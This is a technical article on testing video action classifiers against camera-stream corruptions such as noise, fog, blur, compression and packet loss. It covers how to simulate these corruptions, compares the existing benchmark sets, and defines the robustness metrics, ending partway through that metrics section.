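# Robustness of video classifiers to random and structured input corruption

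## What input corruption is and how it differs from an attack

A video classifier is a program that takes a short clip and returns one label from a fixed list, most often the name of an action, such as "playing guitar". Researchers mostly train and test these programs on clean clips, but the video from cameras in use is worse. Sensors add noise in dim light, fog obscures the scene, encoders discard detail to save bandwidth, and networks lose packets. Input corruption is the general name for such degradations. It differs from an attack, in which someone changes the input to fool the classifier, usually under a limit on the size of the change.

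"Robust" can mean resistant to corruption or to attack, so a claim that a classifier is robust can be ambiguous. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), whose *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* set the pattern for corruption tests on still images, observed that the popularity of attack research had often made "adversarial robustness" interchangeable with "robustness". They noted that speech recognition researchers had instead paid more attention to street noise and background chatter than to adversarial audio, because the noise was always present and remained an unsolved problem.

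The input to a video classifier can be corrupted in ways that have little in common. Suppose a four-second clip, shot at 30 frames a second, shows a hand pushing a coin across a table from left to right. Every pixel may be grainy because the room was dark. The lens may have a greasy thumbprint on its left side. Or a packet from the camera may be lost, so that part of the picture freezes or breaks into blocks for a second.

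### From clip to label

A video holds more frames than most networks can process at once, so the first step is to discard most of them. The coin clip has 120 frames. A network that takes every 15th frame, starting with the first, receives eight: 1, 16, 31, 46, 61, 76, 91 and 106.

The next step depends on the type of network. A 3D convolutional network slides small learned filters over height, width and time, so each filter responds to a pattern in a few neighbouring pixels and frames. *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example with two branches. One branch typically takes every 16th frame, about two a second, to capture what is in the scene, and a lighter branch takes eight times as many to capture motion.

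A transformer cuts the frames into patches and applies an operation called attention, which computes for each patch a weighted mixture of information from other patches, with weights that depend on the patches' content. Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) built TimeSformer from attention alone in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*. By default, it takes eight frames of 224 × 224 pixels and cuts each into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, for a total of 1,568 patches per clip. In the version that worked best, each patch first exchanges information with the patches at the same position in the other frames, then with the other patches in its own frame. A last layer turns the result into one score per class.

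The final step is to average the scores from several views of the video. Feichtenhofer and colleagues draw ten clips from each video and take three crops of each, which gives 30 views. Bertasius and colleagues use three crops of a single clip from the middle of the video. A fault that lasts half a second affects only some of the 30 views, and the others can outweigh it in the average. Three crops of one clip share the same frames, so a frame that breaks up from edge to edge spoils all three. This difference alone can lead to different accuracy figures for the same network under the same packet loss.

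### Kinetics and Something-Something

Two datasets recur in the literature, and a result on one may not carry over to the other. Kinetics-400 has about 240,000 training videos from YouTube in 400 classes of human action. Something-Something V2 (SSv2) has 220,847 short clips in 174 classes. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues made its first version, described in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017), because labels in many earlier datasets could be guessed fairly well from a single image. They started from the labels rather than from existing videos, giving crowd workers a template such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and asking them to film themselves acting it out with objects of their own choice. The object therefore reveals little about the label. Some pairs of SSv2 classes differ only in direction. *Quantifying and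 Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) gives the example of "moving something from right-to-left" and its mirror image. Similarly, a single frame of the coin clip shows a hand, a coin and a table, but not the direction of movement.

Time matters more on SSv2 than on Kinetics-400. Bertasius and colleagues trained a TimeSformer whose attention worked only within frames. On Kinetics-400 it reached 76.9%, against 78.0% for the version with attention over time. On SSv2 it reached 36.6%, against 59.5%. (Newer models do better on SSv2. *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (2026) lists 73.0% for UniFormerV2 and 74.0% for V-JEPA 2.) Zhou, Andonian and colleagues had earlier isolated frame order more directly in *Temporal Relational Reasoning in Videos* (2017). They kept the same image network and eight frames, and changed only how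 the network combined the frames. Plain averaging, which ignores order, scored 63.34% on a 200-class Kinetics set, and an order-aware combination scored 63.18%. On the first version of Something-Something, averaging scored 19.53% and the order-aware combination scored 34.44%.

Kinetics and Something-Something differ only in how much their classes depend on time, though. In *Only Time Can Tell*, Sevilla-Lara, Zha and colleagues (2019) showed people videos with the frames in shuffled order, alternating between the left and right half of the screen to suppress any impression of motion, and asked them to pick the action from 5 to 15 similar ones. They chose the classes that need time mainly by a large fall in viewers' accuracy, which gave 32 classes from Kinetics and only 18 from Something-Something. The threshold was higher for Something-Something (a fall of 60%, against 40% for Kinetics), but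 viewers could still recognize many of its classes after shuffling. The 36.6% accuracy of a network without attention over time is also far above the 0.6% expected from guessing among 174 classes.

Still, the difference shows up under corruption. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) applied the same simulated corruptions to subsets of both datasets. Changing the frame rate lowered the accuracy of each of eight networks by less than 2 percentage points on the Kinetics subset, but by 3.4 to 11.9 points on the SSv2 subset. Testing on Kinetics therefore reveals very little about whether a classifier can handle disturbed timing.

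### Average case, worst case and guarantee

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as an expected accuracy:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\,\big]$$

Here *x* is a clean clip, *y* is its true label and *f* is the classifier. *D* is the distribution of clips, and *C* is the distribution of corruptions that will occur in the camera's footage. For each corruption *c*, we apply it to the clips and record how often the classifier is right. We then average over corruptions, weighting each by how often it occurs. For the coin clip, *c(x)* is the grainy version under one corruption and the smeared version under another.

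*R* depends on *C*, which nobody knows exactly. Yi and colleagues estimate *R* by giving equal weight to twelve types of corruption at five severities, a convention that doesn't match the mix any particular camera encounters. In their test, TimeSformer scored 55.3% under fog and 75.4% under packet loss. On those figures, the same classifier would have an *R* of about 57% on a harbour camera whose corrupted footage is nine parts fog to one part packet loss, and about 73% on an indoor camera with a bad wireless link and the opposite mixture.

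*A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) states a further condition of the definition, that the training data contain none of the corruptions in *C*. A model trained on simulated fog may well score better on simulated fog. That can be useful, but the score doesn't show how well the model handles corruptions that were absent from its training data.

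Attack research replaces the average with a minimum. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common formulation as the lowest accuracy over all changes δ whose norm stays below a budget *b*. Read literally, their formula makes one δ serve for every clip. Attack tests usually search for a fresh δ for each clip, so the quantity of interest is

$$A(b) = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p < b\big)$$

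δ has no probability distribution here. If any change in the ball causes an error, the clip counts as a failure, even if a camera would never produce that change. An effective attack also depends on the model, as Wang and colleagues stress, while a corruption does not. A tester can therefore corrupt a set of clips once and run every candidate classifier on it, but must search for new attacks for each classifier.

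A certificate is a proof, or a statistical bound with a stated error rate, that the prediction for a single input stays the same under every perturbation δ with norm below some *r*, the certified radius. It does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, since a classifier that gives every clip the same label has an unlimited radius on all of them. The useful measure is certified accuracy at *r*, the share of clips that the classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least *r*.

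For a given norm and radius, certified accuracy is at most *A(r)*, leaving aside the error rate of statistical certificates, and *A(r)* is at most the accuracy that remains after any actual attack. An attack may therefore fail only because it is weak, and a certificate may fall short of *r* only because its proof is loose. If every corruption in *C* stayed inside the ball, certified accuracy would be a lower bound on *R*. But common corruptions often fall far outside the ball, and then neither certified accuracy nor *A(r)* bounds *R* from either side.

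Some evidence suggests that robustness to corruption and robustness to attack do not always go together. In *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on video classifiers, UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy but was highly vulnerable, while some older, less accurate networks resisted comparatively well. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested five video encoders under six corruptions on EGTEA, a set of first-person kitchen videos. Excluding elastic distortion, which was an outlier, ranking the encoders by the share of accuracy they kept gave the same order as ranking them by clean accuracy. Clean accuracy therefore tracked resistance to corruption in one study but did not predict resistance to attack in the other. The studies used different models and datasets, so this evidence is weak.

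### Random and structured corruption

Grain, thumbprint and lost packet differ in how the damage in one place relates to the damage elsewhere.

Grain in video shot in a dark room is largely shot noise, which arises because light reaches the sensor in discrete photons. It is a random corruption because the error in each pixel of each frame is independent of all the others. Independent errors partly cancel when averaged. If the error has a standard deviation of 10 grey levels (on the usual scale from 0 to 255), its average over a 16 × 16 patch has a standard deviation of 10/√256, or about 0.6. Noise can still do harm because networks also compute differences between neighbouring pixels, which amplifies independent errors. In the Kinetics test by Yi and colleagues, shot noise cut the SlowFast network's accuracy from 69.2% to 33.4%, its worst result among the twelve corruptions.

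The thumbprint is a structured corruption, meaning its damage is correlated across pixels or frames. It blurs the same region in all eight frames that the network receives, so averaging over frames does not help. The coin is blurry while it is on the left and sharp once it has moved right.

The damage from the lost packet is also structured in time, because video codecs store most frames as changes relative to other frames and only occasionally store a complete picture. Suppose frames 1 and 61 of the coin clip are complete pictures and the packet belongs to frame 20. The decoder then reconstructs frames 21 to 60 from faulty data, and the damage reaches two of the eight frames that the network receives, 31 and 46. If the lost packet had belonged to frame 50, one second later, the damage would have covered frames 50 to 60. The network receives none of those frames, so its answer would not change.

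Corruptions can be structured across pixels or across frames, and the benchmark literature classifies them mainly by their structure across frames. Yi and colleagues call a corruption spatial if it depends only on the content of a single frame, as with fog, rain, contrast and shot noise, and temporal if it arises from a run of frames, as with motion blur, compression, bit errors, packet loss and a changed frame rate. By this definition the thumbprint is spatial, although it persists through the whole clip. Rain is also hard to classify. Yi and colleagues call it spatial, but it did more harm on SSv2 than contrast did, and they suspect that it damages information about motion. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) objects that benchmarks that apply image corruptions frame by frame miss how video degrades over time. This objection applies to the thumbprint, because a simulation that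 drew a new smear for every frame would produce flicker, which is a different corruption.

### Why a norm is a poor measure of corruption

Attack research reasonably uses norms because a viewer cannot notice a change that is small enough in every pixel, so the true label must stay the same. Norms would suit corruption tests only if every change that preserves the label were small, but large changes can preserve it too.

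The eight frames of the coin clip, at 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels, contain 1,204,224 numbers. A passing cloud or an automatic exposure might raise every number by 10 grey levels, which a viewer would hardly notice. The L2 norm of that change, the square root of the sum of squares, is 10 × √1,204,224, or about 10,970. If instead an 11 × 11 square covering the coin changes by 200 levels in each frame, 2,904 numbers are affected and the norm is 200 × √2,904, or about 10,780. This second change is slightly smaller in L2, but it hides the coin, so the viewer can no longer tell what, if anything, the hand is pushing.

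| Change to the eight frames | L2 norm | L-infinity norm (largest single change) | PSNR | For a viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values up by 10 levels | 10,970 | 10 | 28 dB | Slightly brighter |
| Independent noise, standard deviation 10 | about 10,970 | about 50 | 28 dB | Visible grain |
| 11 × 11 square over the coin, changed by 200 | 10,780 | 200 | 28 dB | The coin is gone |

The L-infinity norm does separate the three rows, but it doesn't measure how much of the clip is affected, so one dead pixel that is off by 200 levels scores the same as the hidden coin. The L2 norm has a further problem with video because it grows with the number of frames. The same brightness shift has twice the L2 norm over 32 frames as over eight, though the picture is no worse.

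Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of picture quality, has the same problem because it is the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale. *VCR-Bench* reports PSNR for attacks, along with measures intended to match human perception more closely. SSIM compares local structure, LPIPS compares the internal features of a neural network, and VMAF predicts how viewers would rate the video. These describe the damage better than a norm does, but none of them measures whether the classifier still gets the label right. A brightness shift that is harmless to a viewer may still cause a classifier to make mistakes, so measuring its accuracy requires running it on the corrupted clips.

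### What a tester has to settle

Testing a classifier for a given camera, or judging a claim that one is robust, involves a series of questions, each of which depends on the earlier answers.

1. Which corruptions does the camera stream produce, how strong and how frequent are they, and how faithfully can software imitate them?
2. How much accuracy does the classifier lose, in absolute terms and relative to its clean accuracy?
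3. What have published benchmarks already found about classifiers of the same type?
4. Does a good score in an attack test carry any information about these corruptions?
5. Is a certified radius ever large enough to contain them?
6. If it isn't, can a guarantee cover the corruption itself, for instance every brightness shift up to 10 levels?
7. Which changes to training, or to the model while it is in use, win accuracy back, and what do they cost on clean clips?
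8. Do the answers from simulated corruption hold on the real camera?

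## Choosing and simulating the corruptions of a camera stream

Light from the scene passes through air and a lens to a sensor, and the resulting signal passes through image-processing software, an encoder, a network and a decoder before it reaches the classifier. Each stage can damage the picture, and earlier stages may already have damaged its input. To simulate a particular camera, a tester needs to know which stages it has, what goes wrong at each, and how long the damage lasts.

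| Stage | Typical corruption | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|
| Scene and weather | Fog, rain, snow, dim light | Fog drifts over seconds, rain streaks differ in every frame |
| Lens and mounting | Defocus, dirt, frost, shake | Dirt stays for the whole clip, shake varies smoothly |
| Sensor | Shot noise, electronic noise, fixed-pattern noise | New in every frame, except for the fixed pattern |
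| Image processing | Wrong exposure or colour, smearing from noise removal | Follows changes in the scene |
| Encoder | Blocks, missing texture | Varies with motion and between types of frame |
| Network | Bit errors, lost or late packets | Often comes in bursts |
| Decoder | Frozen or patched picture | Lasts until the next complete picture |
| Frame sampler | Missing, repeated or unevenly spaced frames | Depends on the frame rate |

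### Fog and blur

Fog dims the light from an object and adds scattered light of its own. The usual model for one pixel is

$$y = x\,e^{-\beta d} + a\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where *x* is the clean value, *d* the distance to the object, β the density of the fog and *a* its brightness. At a density of 0.02 per metre, a person 10 metres from a harbour camera keeps 82% of their contrast, while a boat 100 metres away keeps only 14%.

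A simulation that ignores distance misses this difference. The fog in ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich's set of corrupted photographs, comes from an algorithm that generates random cloud textures. A later set, ImageNet-3DCC, applies 3D common corruptions, which use the geometry of the scene. Wang and colleagues list twelve types in it, including 3D fog, separate blurs for near and far focus, and separate motion blurs for movement across the view and along it. These corruptions apply to single images. In a video, the estimated distances would also have to agree from frame to frame, or the fog would flicker.

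Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the clean pixels around it. The weights *k* form a kernel, and applying the same kernel at every position is a convolution:

$$y(u) = \sum_{v} k(v)\,x(u-v), \qquad \sum_{v} k(v) = 1$$

Here *u* is a pixel position and *v* runs over the offsets in the kernel. A disc with equal weights simulates an out-of-focus lens, and a straight line simulates a camera that moves sideways during the exposure. Weights proportional to exp(−‖v‖²/2σ²) give Gaussian blur. Zoom blur, from a camera moving quickly towards its subject, needs a different kernel at each position because the streaks grow longer with distance from the centre.

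A single kernel also fails when an object moves in front of a still camera. If the coin travels 5 pixels per frame and the shutter stays open for half of each frame, the coin smears over 2.5 pixels while the table stays sharp. In dim light the exposure may last almost the whole frame, which nearly doubles the smear. The benchmark in *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* simulates this uneven blur more closely by using motion between frames to blur faster regions more strongly.

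### Four formulas for random noise

Let *x* be a clean pixel value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and let η be a new draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel and frame. In every formula below, results less than 0 become 0 and results greater than 1 become 1.

| Noise | Corrupted value *y* | Standard deviation at *x* = 0.2 | Standard deviation at *x* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | $x + \sigma\eta$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
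| Shot, *N* = 100 | $\mathrm{Poisson}(Nx)/N$ | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Speckle, σ = 0.1 | $x + \sigma x\eta$ | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Impulse | 0 or 1 with probability *p*/2 each, otherwise *x* | Replaces a share *p* of values | Replaces a share *p* of values |

In the shot-noise formula, *N* is the number of photons that a white pixel collects. The standard deviation is √(x/N), so cutting the light to a quarter doubles the noise relative to the signal. Gaussian noise is a reasonable approximation of the noise from the electronics that read the sensor. Impulse noise imitates faulty pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich also attribute impulse noise to bit errors, which fits uncompressed pixels but not compressed video, where one wrong bit can spoil a large area.

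The Poisson formula applies to light intensity, but cameras typically store roughly the 1/2.2 power of intensity, which reserves more of the scale for dark tones. This conversion makes shot noise nearly uniform, with a standard deviation only about 23% larger at 1% of full light than at white. Applying the Poisson formula directly to the stored values wrongly makes the noise in that dark area about a third as strong as at white. A simulation can avoid this error by raising the stored values to the power 2.2, adding the noise and converting back.

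Noise removal inside the camera averages neighbouring pixels, and sometimes neighbouring frames. The noise that remains is blotchy and no longer independent, and none of the four formulas reproduces this.

### Fixed-pattern noise

The pixels of a sensor differ slightly in sensitivity and in the value they return in darkness. The resulting pattern stays the same from frame to frame:

$$y_t(u) = \big(1 + g(u)\big)\,x_t(u) + b(u) + \text{random noise}$$

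Only the scene *x* and the random noise change with the frame number *t*. The sensitivity errors *g* and the offsets *b* are fixed for a given camera, so a simulation draws them once and reuses them for every frame. They often form vertical stripes, because many sensors read each column through its own circuit.

Fixed-pattern noise and random noise harm different computations. Fixed-pattern noise adds the same offsets to every frame, so in the coin clip the stripes stay still while the coin slides beneath them. Averaging eight frames cuts independent noise to about 35% of its strength but leaves these offsets untouched. Subtracting one frame from the next cancels the offsets but increases independent noise by a factor of √2. Random noise should therefore do more harm to a network that relies on changes between frames, while extra frames don't reduce the effect of fixed-pattern noise on a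 network that relies on appearance.

### Predicted frames and compression

H.264 and its successor H.265 are widely used video codecs. The occasional complete pictures are called I-frames, and the frames stored as changes are called predicted frames, which are either P-frames or B-frames. For a P-frame, the encoder cuts the picture into blocks and searches an earlier frame for an area similar to each block. It stores each block's displacement, called a motion vector, and the remaining difference. B-frames can combine two predictions, usually one from an earlier frame and one from a later frame.

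In simplified form, the decoder rebuilds a P-frame as

$$\hat{x}_t = \mathrm{shift}(\hat{x}_{t-1}, m_t) + r_t$$

where *m* stands for the motion vectors and *r* for the stored difference. If the previous frame contains an error *e*, the new frame contains shift(*e*, *m*). The error moves along with the picture. The stored difference cannot remove it, because the encoder computed that difference from an undamaged frame.

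Compression loses detail in a separate stage, where the encoder converts the differences into frequency components and rounds these to multiples of a step size. Larger steps need fewer bits, but they erase faint texture and make block edges visible. In both codecs, raising the quantization parameter by 6 doubles the step size.

The step is commonly controlled in one of two ways, which corrupt the video differently. Constant rate factor (CRF) varies the bit rate to keep visual quality roughly equal, while average bit rate (ABR) varies the quality to meet a target data rate. ABR can therefore corrupt some classes more than others. At the same ABR setting, the coin clip stays sharp because most of the table never changes, but a dancing crowd filmed by a moving camera may break into blocks. ABR is the right choice for simulating a link of limited capacity, but only at the camera's own resolution.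 A 1920 × 1080 frame has about 20 times as many pixels as a 426 × 240 copy, so a bit rate that ruins the original may leave the copy almost intact.

### How far one lost packet spreads

When a packet is lost, the decoder usually fills the gap by copying from an earlier frame. If the video shows a coin sliding across a still table, the copied patch is invisible on the table, but the coin appears in its old position. Motion vectors in later frames then copy the wrong pieces of the picture. A bit error can do similar damage, because codecs compress data so tightly that one wrong bit can make the decoder misread the rest of a slice, the part of a frame that it can decode on its own. On most internet connections, a checksum detects the wrong bit and the receiver discards the packet, so the bit error becomes a packet loss.

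As before, the damage lasts until the next I-frame, which strictly must also stop later frames from referring back past it. Suppose the encoder splits the 120-frame coin clip into groups of 30, with I-frames at 1, 31, 61 and 91. Each P-frame refers to the frame before it, and there are no B-frames. An I-frame takes ten packets because it is a complete picture, and a P-frame takes one, so each group has 39 packets. The classifier again receives every 15th frame, so it gets two from each group, such as 31 and 46 from the second. If one packet of the second group goes missing, the result depends on where it belonged:

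| Lost packet belongs to | Chance | Damaged frames in the stream | Damaged frames at the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame 31 (the I-frame) | 10 in 39 | 30 | 31 and 46 |
| One of frames 32 to 46 | 15 in 39 | 15 to 29 | 46 |
| One of frames 47 to 60 | 14 in 39 | 1 to 14 | None |

On average, one lost packet damages 0.9 of the eight frames. Even a small loss rate can affect many clips, because each clip has 100 packets, 25 in each group, whose loss can damage a frame that the classifier receives. If the network loses 1% of packets independently, the chance that all 100 arrive is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so 63% of clips reach the classifier with at least one damaged frame.

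The damage also depends on where the clip starts. Half of the frames in this example are I-frames, which is the most favorable alignment possible. If the sampler starts at frame 15 instead, it takes the 15th and 30th frame of every group, and one lost packet damages 1.6 of the eight frames on average. In a real stream, the groups aren't aligned with the classifier's clips, so a simulation should start the clip at a random point in the group.

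These figures can be better or worse in real streams. Encoders store some blocks of P-frames without prediction, which repairs parts of the picture before the next I-frame. Losing a B-frame that no other frame refers to damages only that frame. But low-bandwidth cameras often use groups much longer than 30 frames, and bursts of losses can hit several frames in one group.

### What the benchmark sets contain

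Ready-made corrupted datasets save a tester some of this work, but each covers only part of the chain. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to still images. Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C, by Yi and colleagues, apply 12 types, half of them temporal, to videos from 200 Kinetics classes and 87 SSv2 classes. In *A Large-scale Robustness Analysis of Video Action Recognition Models*, Schiappa, Biyani and colleagues (2023) corrupted the test sets of four action datasets to make HMDB51-P, UCF101-P, Kinetics400-P and SSv2-P.

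The "-P" sets have 18 types of perturbation at five severities each, for a total of 90. Counted the same way, ImageNet-C has 75 perturbations from 15 types, and the sets by Yi and colleagues have 60 from 12 types.

| Stage | ImageNet-C | Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C | "-P" sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and weather | Fog, snow, brightness, contrast | Fog, rain, brightness, contrast | None |
| Lens and mounting | Defocus, frosted glass, frost, motion blur, zoom blur | Motion blur | Defocus, motion blur, zoom blur, fixed rotation, random rotation, translation |
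| Sensor | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Shot | Gaussian, shot, impulse, speckle |
| Image processing | Pixelation | Saturation | None |
| Encoder | JPEG | H.265 with CRF, H.265 with ABR | JPEG, MPEG-1, MPEG-2 |
| Network | None | Bit errors, packet loss | None |
| Decoder and frame sampler | None | Changed frame rate | Freezing, changed sampling rate, reversal, two kinds of shuffling |

The remaining type in ImageNet-C, elastic distortion, stretches small regions of the picture and does not match any stage of an ordinary camera. ImageNet-C also has no corruptions that depend on more than one frame. JPEG compresses each image separately, so its errors do not carry over from one frame to the next.

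Yi and colleagues deliberately reduced the share of noise and blur and added more environmental changes and system errors. As a result, their sets are the only ones among the three families that test transmission faults, but they have no defocus and only one kind of sensor noise. The "-P" sets cover camera movement and frame order well but omit weather and transmission faults. Their video codecs, MPEG-1 and MPEG-2, are also older than H.264. None of the three families includes fixed-pattern noise or the smearing left by noise removal.

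Some of the frame-order changes in the "-P" sets can show whether a network uses time at all, but they imitate camera faults poorly. Reversal, for example, plays the clip backwards, which can change the correct answer on SSv2. A coin that moved from left to right now moves from right to left, and a classifier that reports this correctly is marked wrong. A low score under reversal is therefore not evidence of poor robustness on classes that depend on direction.

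Shuffling has a different problem, which is that its effect depends on how the classifier samples frames. Schiappa and colleagues shuffle frames within segments of 4 at the mildest severity and 64 at the strongest. A classifier that takes every 15th frame never receives two frames from the same segment of 4 or 8, so shuffling within segments of those sizes cannot change the order of its input and only moves each frame by up to a quarter of a second. The same shuffling is harsher for a network that takes consecutive frames.

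### New damage in every frame, or the same damage throughout

Running image corruption software on a video frame by frame generates new random values for every frame. This is correct for shot noise and roughly correct for rain, since falling drops move far between frames. It is wrong for both the thumbprint and fog. Each image in ImageNet-C has its own fog cloud, so the same procedure would replace the cloud 30 times a second. Similarly, the translation in the "-P" sets crops each frame at a random position, which suits violent shaking but not a pole-mounted camera that sways in the wind.

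Keeping a corruption fixed across frames can be just as unrealistic as redrawing it for each one. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* applies the same noise pattern to every frame of a video for temporal consistency. Its Gaussian noise therefore behaves like fixed-pattern noise, which a network cannot average away over time. Its "Gaussian noise" scores measure robustness to a different corruption than scores from a benchmark that draws new noise for every frame.

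The term "fixed noise" can mislead too. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *DISTRACT*, test trackers, programs that follow one object through a video, and vary both the image quality and the text that describes the object. They compute a seed from the video and the frame number and draw one noise field from it:

$$y_t = \mathrm{round}\big(255 \cdot \mathrm{clip}(x_t + \sigma_s\,\eta_t,\ 0,\ 1)\big)$$

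The noise field η differs from frame to frame, but for a given frame, every severity *s* and every text condition uses the same field. A difference between two results therefore cannot come from different noise. Reusing the noise is also good practice when comparing classifiers, and it takes no extra work. Fixing η in this sense is unrelated to the fixed pattern of a sensor.

Fog and shake lie between the two extremes. A simple way to simulate them is to let a random quantity *z* change gradually:

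$$z_t = \rho\,z_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\eta_t$$

The value of *z* is drawn afresh in every frame when ρ = 0 and never changes when ρ = 1. At 30 frames a second, ρ = 0.977 makes the correlation between *z* and its starting value halve every second. *z* can be the horizontal offset of the picture for shake, or a smooth map of density for fog.

Freezing needs the same care, because real buffering holds one picture for a continuous stretch. Schiappa and colleagues freeze a frame when a value falls below a threshold. If these values are independent from frame to frame, even an 80% chance of freezing gives runs that average only five frames, or a sixth of a second. Such short freezes would barely affect the coin classifier, which takes two frames a second.

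### The order of the steps

A realistic simulation applies corruptions in the order of the camera's stages. Reversing two steps can weaken or exaggerate a corruption considerably.

- **Blur and noise.** The lens blurs the picture before the sensor adds noise. If a program adds noise first, the blur averages most of it away: Gaussian blur with a σ of 2 pixels leaves only 14% of independent noise.

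- **Noise and compression.** Sensor noise reaches the encoder, which either erases faint grain or spends bits on it that the rest of the picture needed. Noise added after decoding stays crisp in a way that a compressed stream would not. ImageNet-C has the right order, since Hendrycks and Dietterich save the noisy images as lightly compressed JPEGs. With Kinetics, the "clean" clips have already been through YouTube's compression, so a tester should add the noise and then encode the clip again.

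- **Resizing.** Suppose the camera delivers 1080 lines and the classifier takes 224. Noise with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels falls to about 6 if it comes before a resize that averages pixels, because each new pixel combines about 23 old ones. Noise added after the resize stays at 30. Two tests with the same σ can therefore differ in strength by a factor of five.

- **Frame sampling.** The encoder has to process the full stream. If a program picks the eight frames first and then encodes them as one group, each prediction has to bridge half a second. A packet lost in the third frame would then damage six of the eight frames, whereas one lost packet in the 30-frame groups above damages at most two.

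Frame rate is a special case because the sampler can create or remove the corruption. Suppose a camera drops from 30 to 10 frames a second to save bandwidth. A sampler that still takes every 15th frame now takes one every 1.5 seconds, so a four-second clip yields three frames instead of eight. A sampler that uses timestamps still selects a frame about every half second.

### Severities set by eye or by measurement

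Most corruption sets use severity levels from 1 to 5, but the levels have no common unit. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar make this unusually easy to check because they publish their whole schedule and measurements of the damage at the strongest level.

| Corruption | Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | PSNR at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | σ as a share of the frame's shorter side | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.064 | 19.5 dB |
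| Gaussian noise | σ on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 6.1 dB |
| Pixelation | Remaining share of width and height | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 22.1 dB |
| JPEG compression | Quality from 1 to 100 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 23.7 dB |

They chose the values so that the steps look clearly different at the video's own resolution, and they describe severity as ranking the levels within each corruption, not as a scale for comparing corruptions. The PSNR figures, from one frame of each of ten videos, confirm that the levels are not comparable across corruptions, since at severity 5 the mean squared error from noise is nearly 60 times that from compression. Noise with a σ of 1.5 turns about three quarters of mid-grey values fully black or white, which no working camera would do. Noise also increases unevenly, by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 at each step until the last, where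 it more than triples. An average over the five levels therefore includes one at which hardly any of the picture remains.

Setting the blur as a share of the frame's size is worth copying because the blur then looks equally strong at different resolutions. The same setting gives a σ of 4.3 pixels on a 1080-line video and 0.9 pixels on a 224-line copy.

Severities chosen by eye are adequate for ranking classifiers on a shared test, but the settings should come from the camera itself when the goal is to predict how a classifier will perform on it. Some settings can be read from the encoder's configuration (codec, bit rate and group-of-pictures length) or from network logs (packet loss rate and burst length), while noise and blur require test recordings. A tester who knows that the stream runs at 500 kilobits a second with 0.5% packet loss can test those values and a worse case instead of five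 arbitrary levels.

### One corruption or several

All three families of benchmark sets apply one corruption at a time, apart from unintended combinations such as the JPEG compression in ImageNet-C. Zlotnikov and Ben-Shahar also apply theirs separately. This makes it clear which corruption caused a loss of accuracy, but on a real camera corruptions tend to occur together. When a room gets dark, the sensor collects fewer photons, the exposure lengthens and blurs the coin, and the encoder has to use its bits on grain. Adding up the separate losses doesn't predict the combined loss, because blur can hide detail that noise would otherwise have destroyed, or two mild corruptions can together cause a misclassification that neither would cause alone.

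A test called "mixed" does not necessarily combine corruptions. In *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval*, one mixed test varies the severity between videos and another varies the type, but each corrupted video has only one corruption. Continuously Changing Corruptions, an image set in the survey by Wang and colleagues, combines corruptions in pairs, with severities that drift over time.

The number of possible tests grows quickly when corruptions are combined. Twelve types at five severities give 60 conditions, and all pairs of different types give 1,650. It is more practical to test a handful of combinations that match the camera's expected conditions. A night test might combine low light, a long exposure, noise removal and the stream's usual bit rate, and a storm test might combine rain, a swaying mount and a lossy radio link. Testing each component alone as well shows which one causes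 most of the accuracy loss.

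## Measuring the loss of accuracy

Running a classifier on the corrupted clips produces one accuracy for each type of corruption at each severity. Most papers summarize these dozens of numbers in one or two scores, but different scores computed from the same numbers can rank classifiers in opposite orders.

### Corrupted accuracy and relative accuracy

Let $A_{\text{clean}}$ be the accuracy on clean clips, in per cent, and $A_{c,s}$ the accuracy under corruption *c* at severity *s*. For $N_c$ types and $N_s$ severities, Yi and colleagues define the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and its relative form (rPC) as

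$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} A_{c,s}, \qquad \text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The mPC is the corrupted accuracy, averaged over all conditions. The rPC is the relative accuracy, or the share of clean accuracy that remains.

Schiappa and colleagues start from the drop instead. Their absolute and relative robustness scores for one condition are

$$\gamma^a = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{c,s}}{100}, \qquad \gamma^r = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}} = \frac{A_{c,s}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

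The ratio $\gamma^r$ is corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. Since $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the same in every condition, averaging $\gamma^r$ over the conditions gives mPC / $A_{\text{clean}}$, which is rPC. "Retention" is another name for the same ratio.

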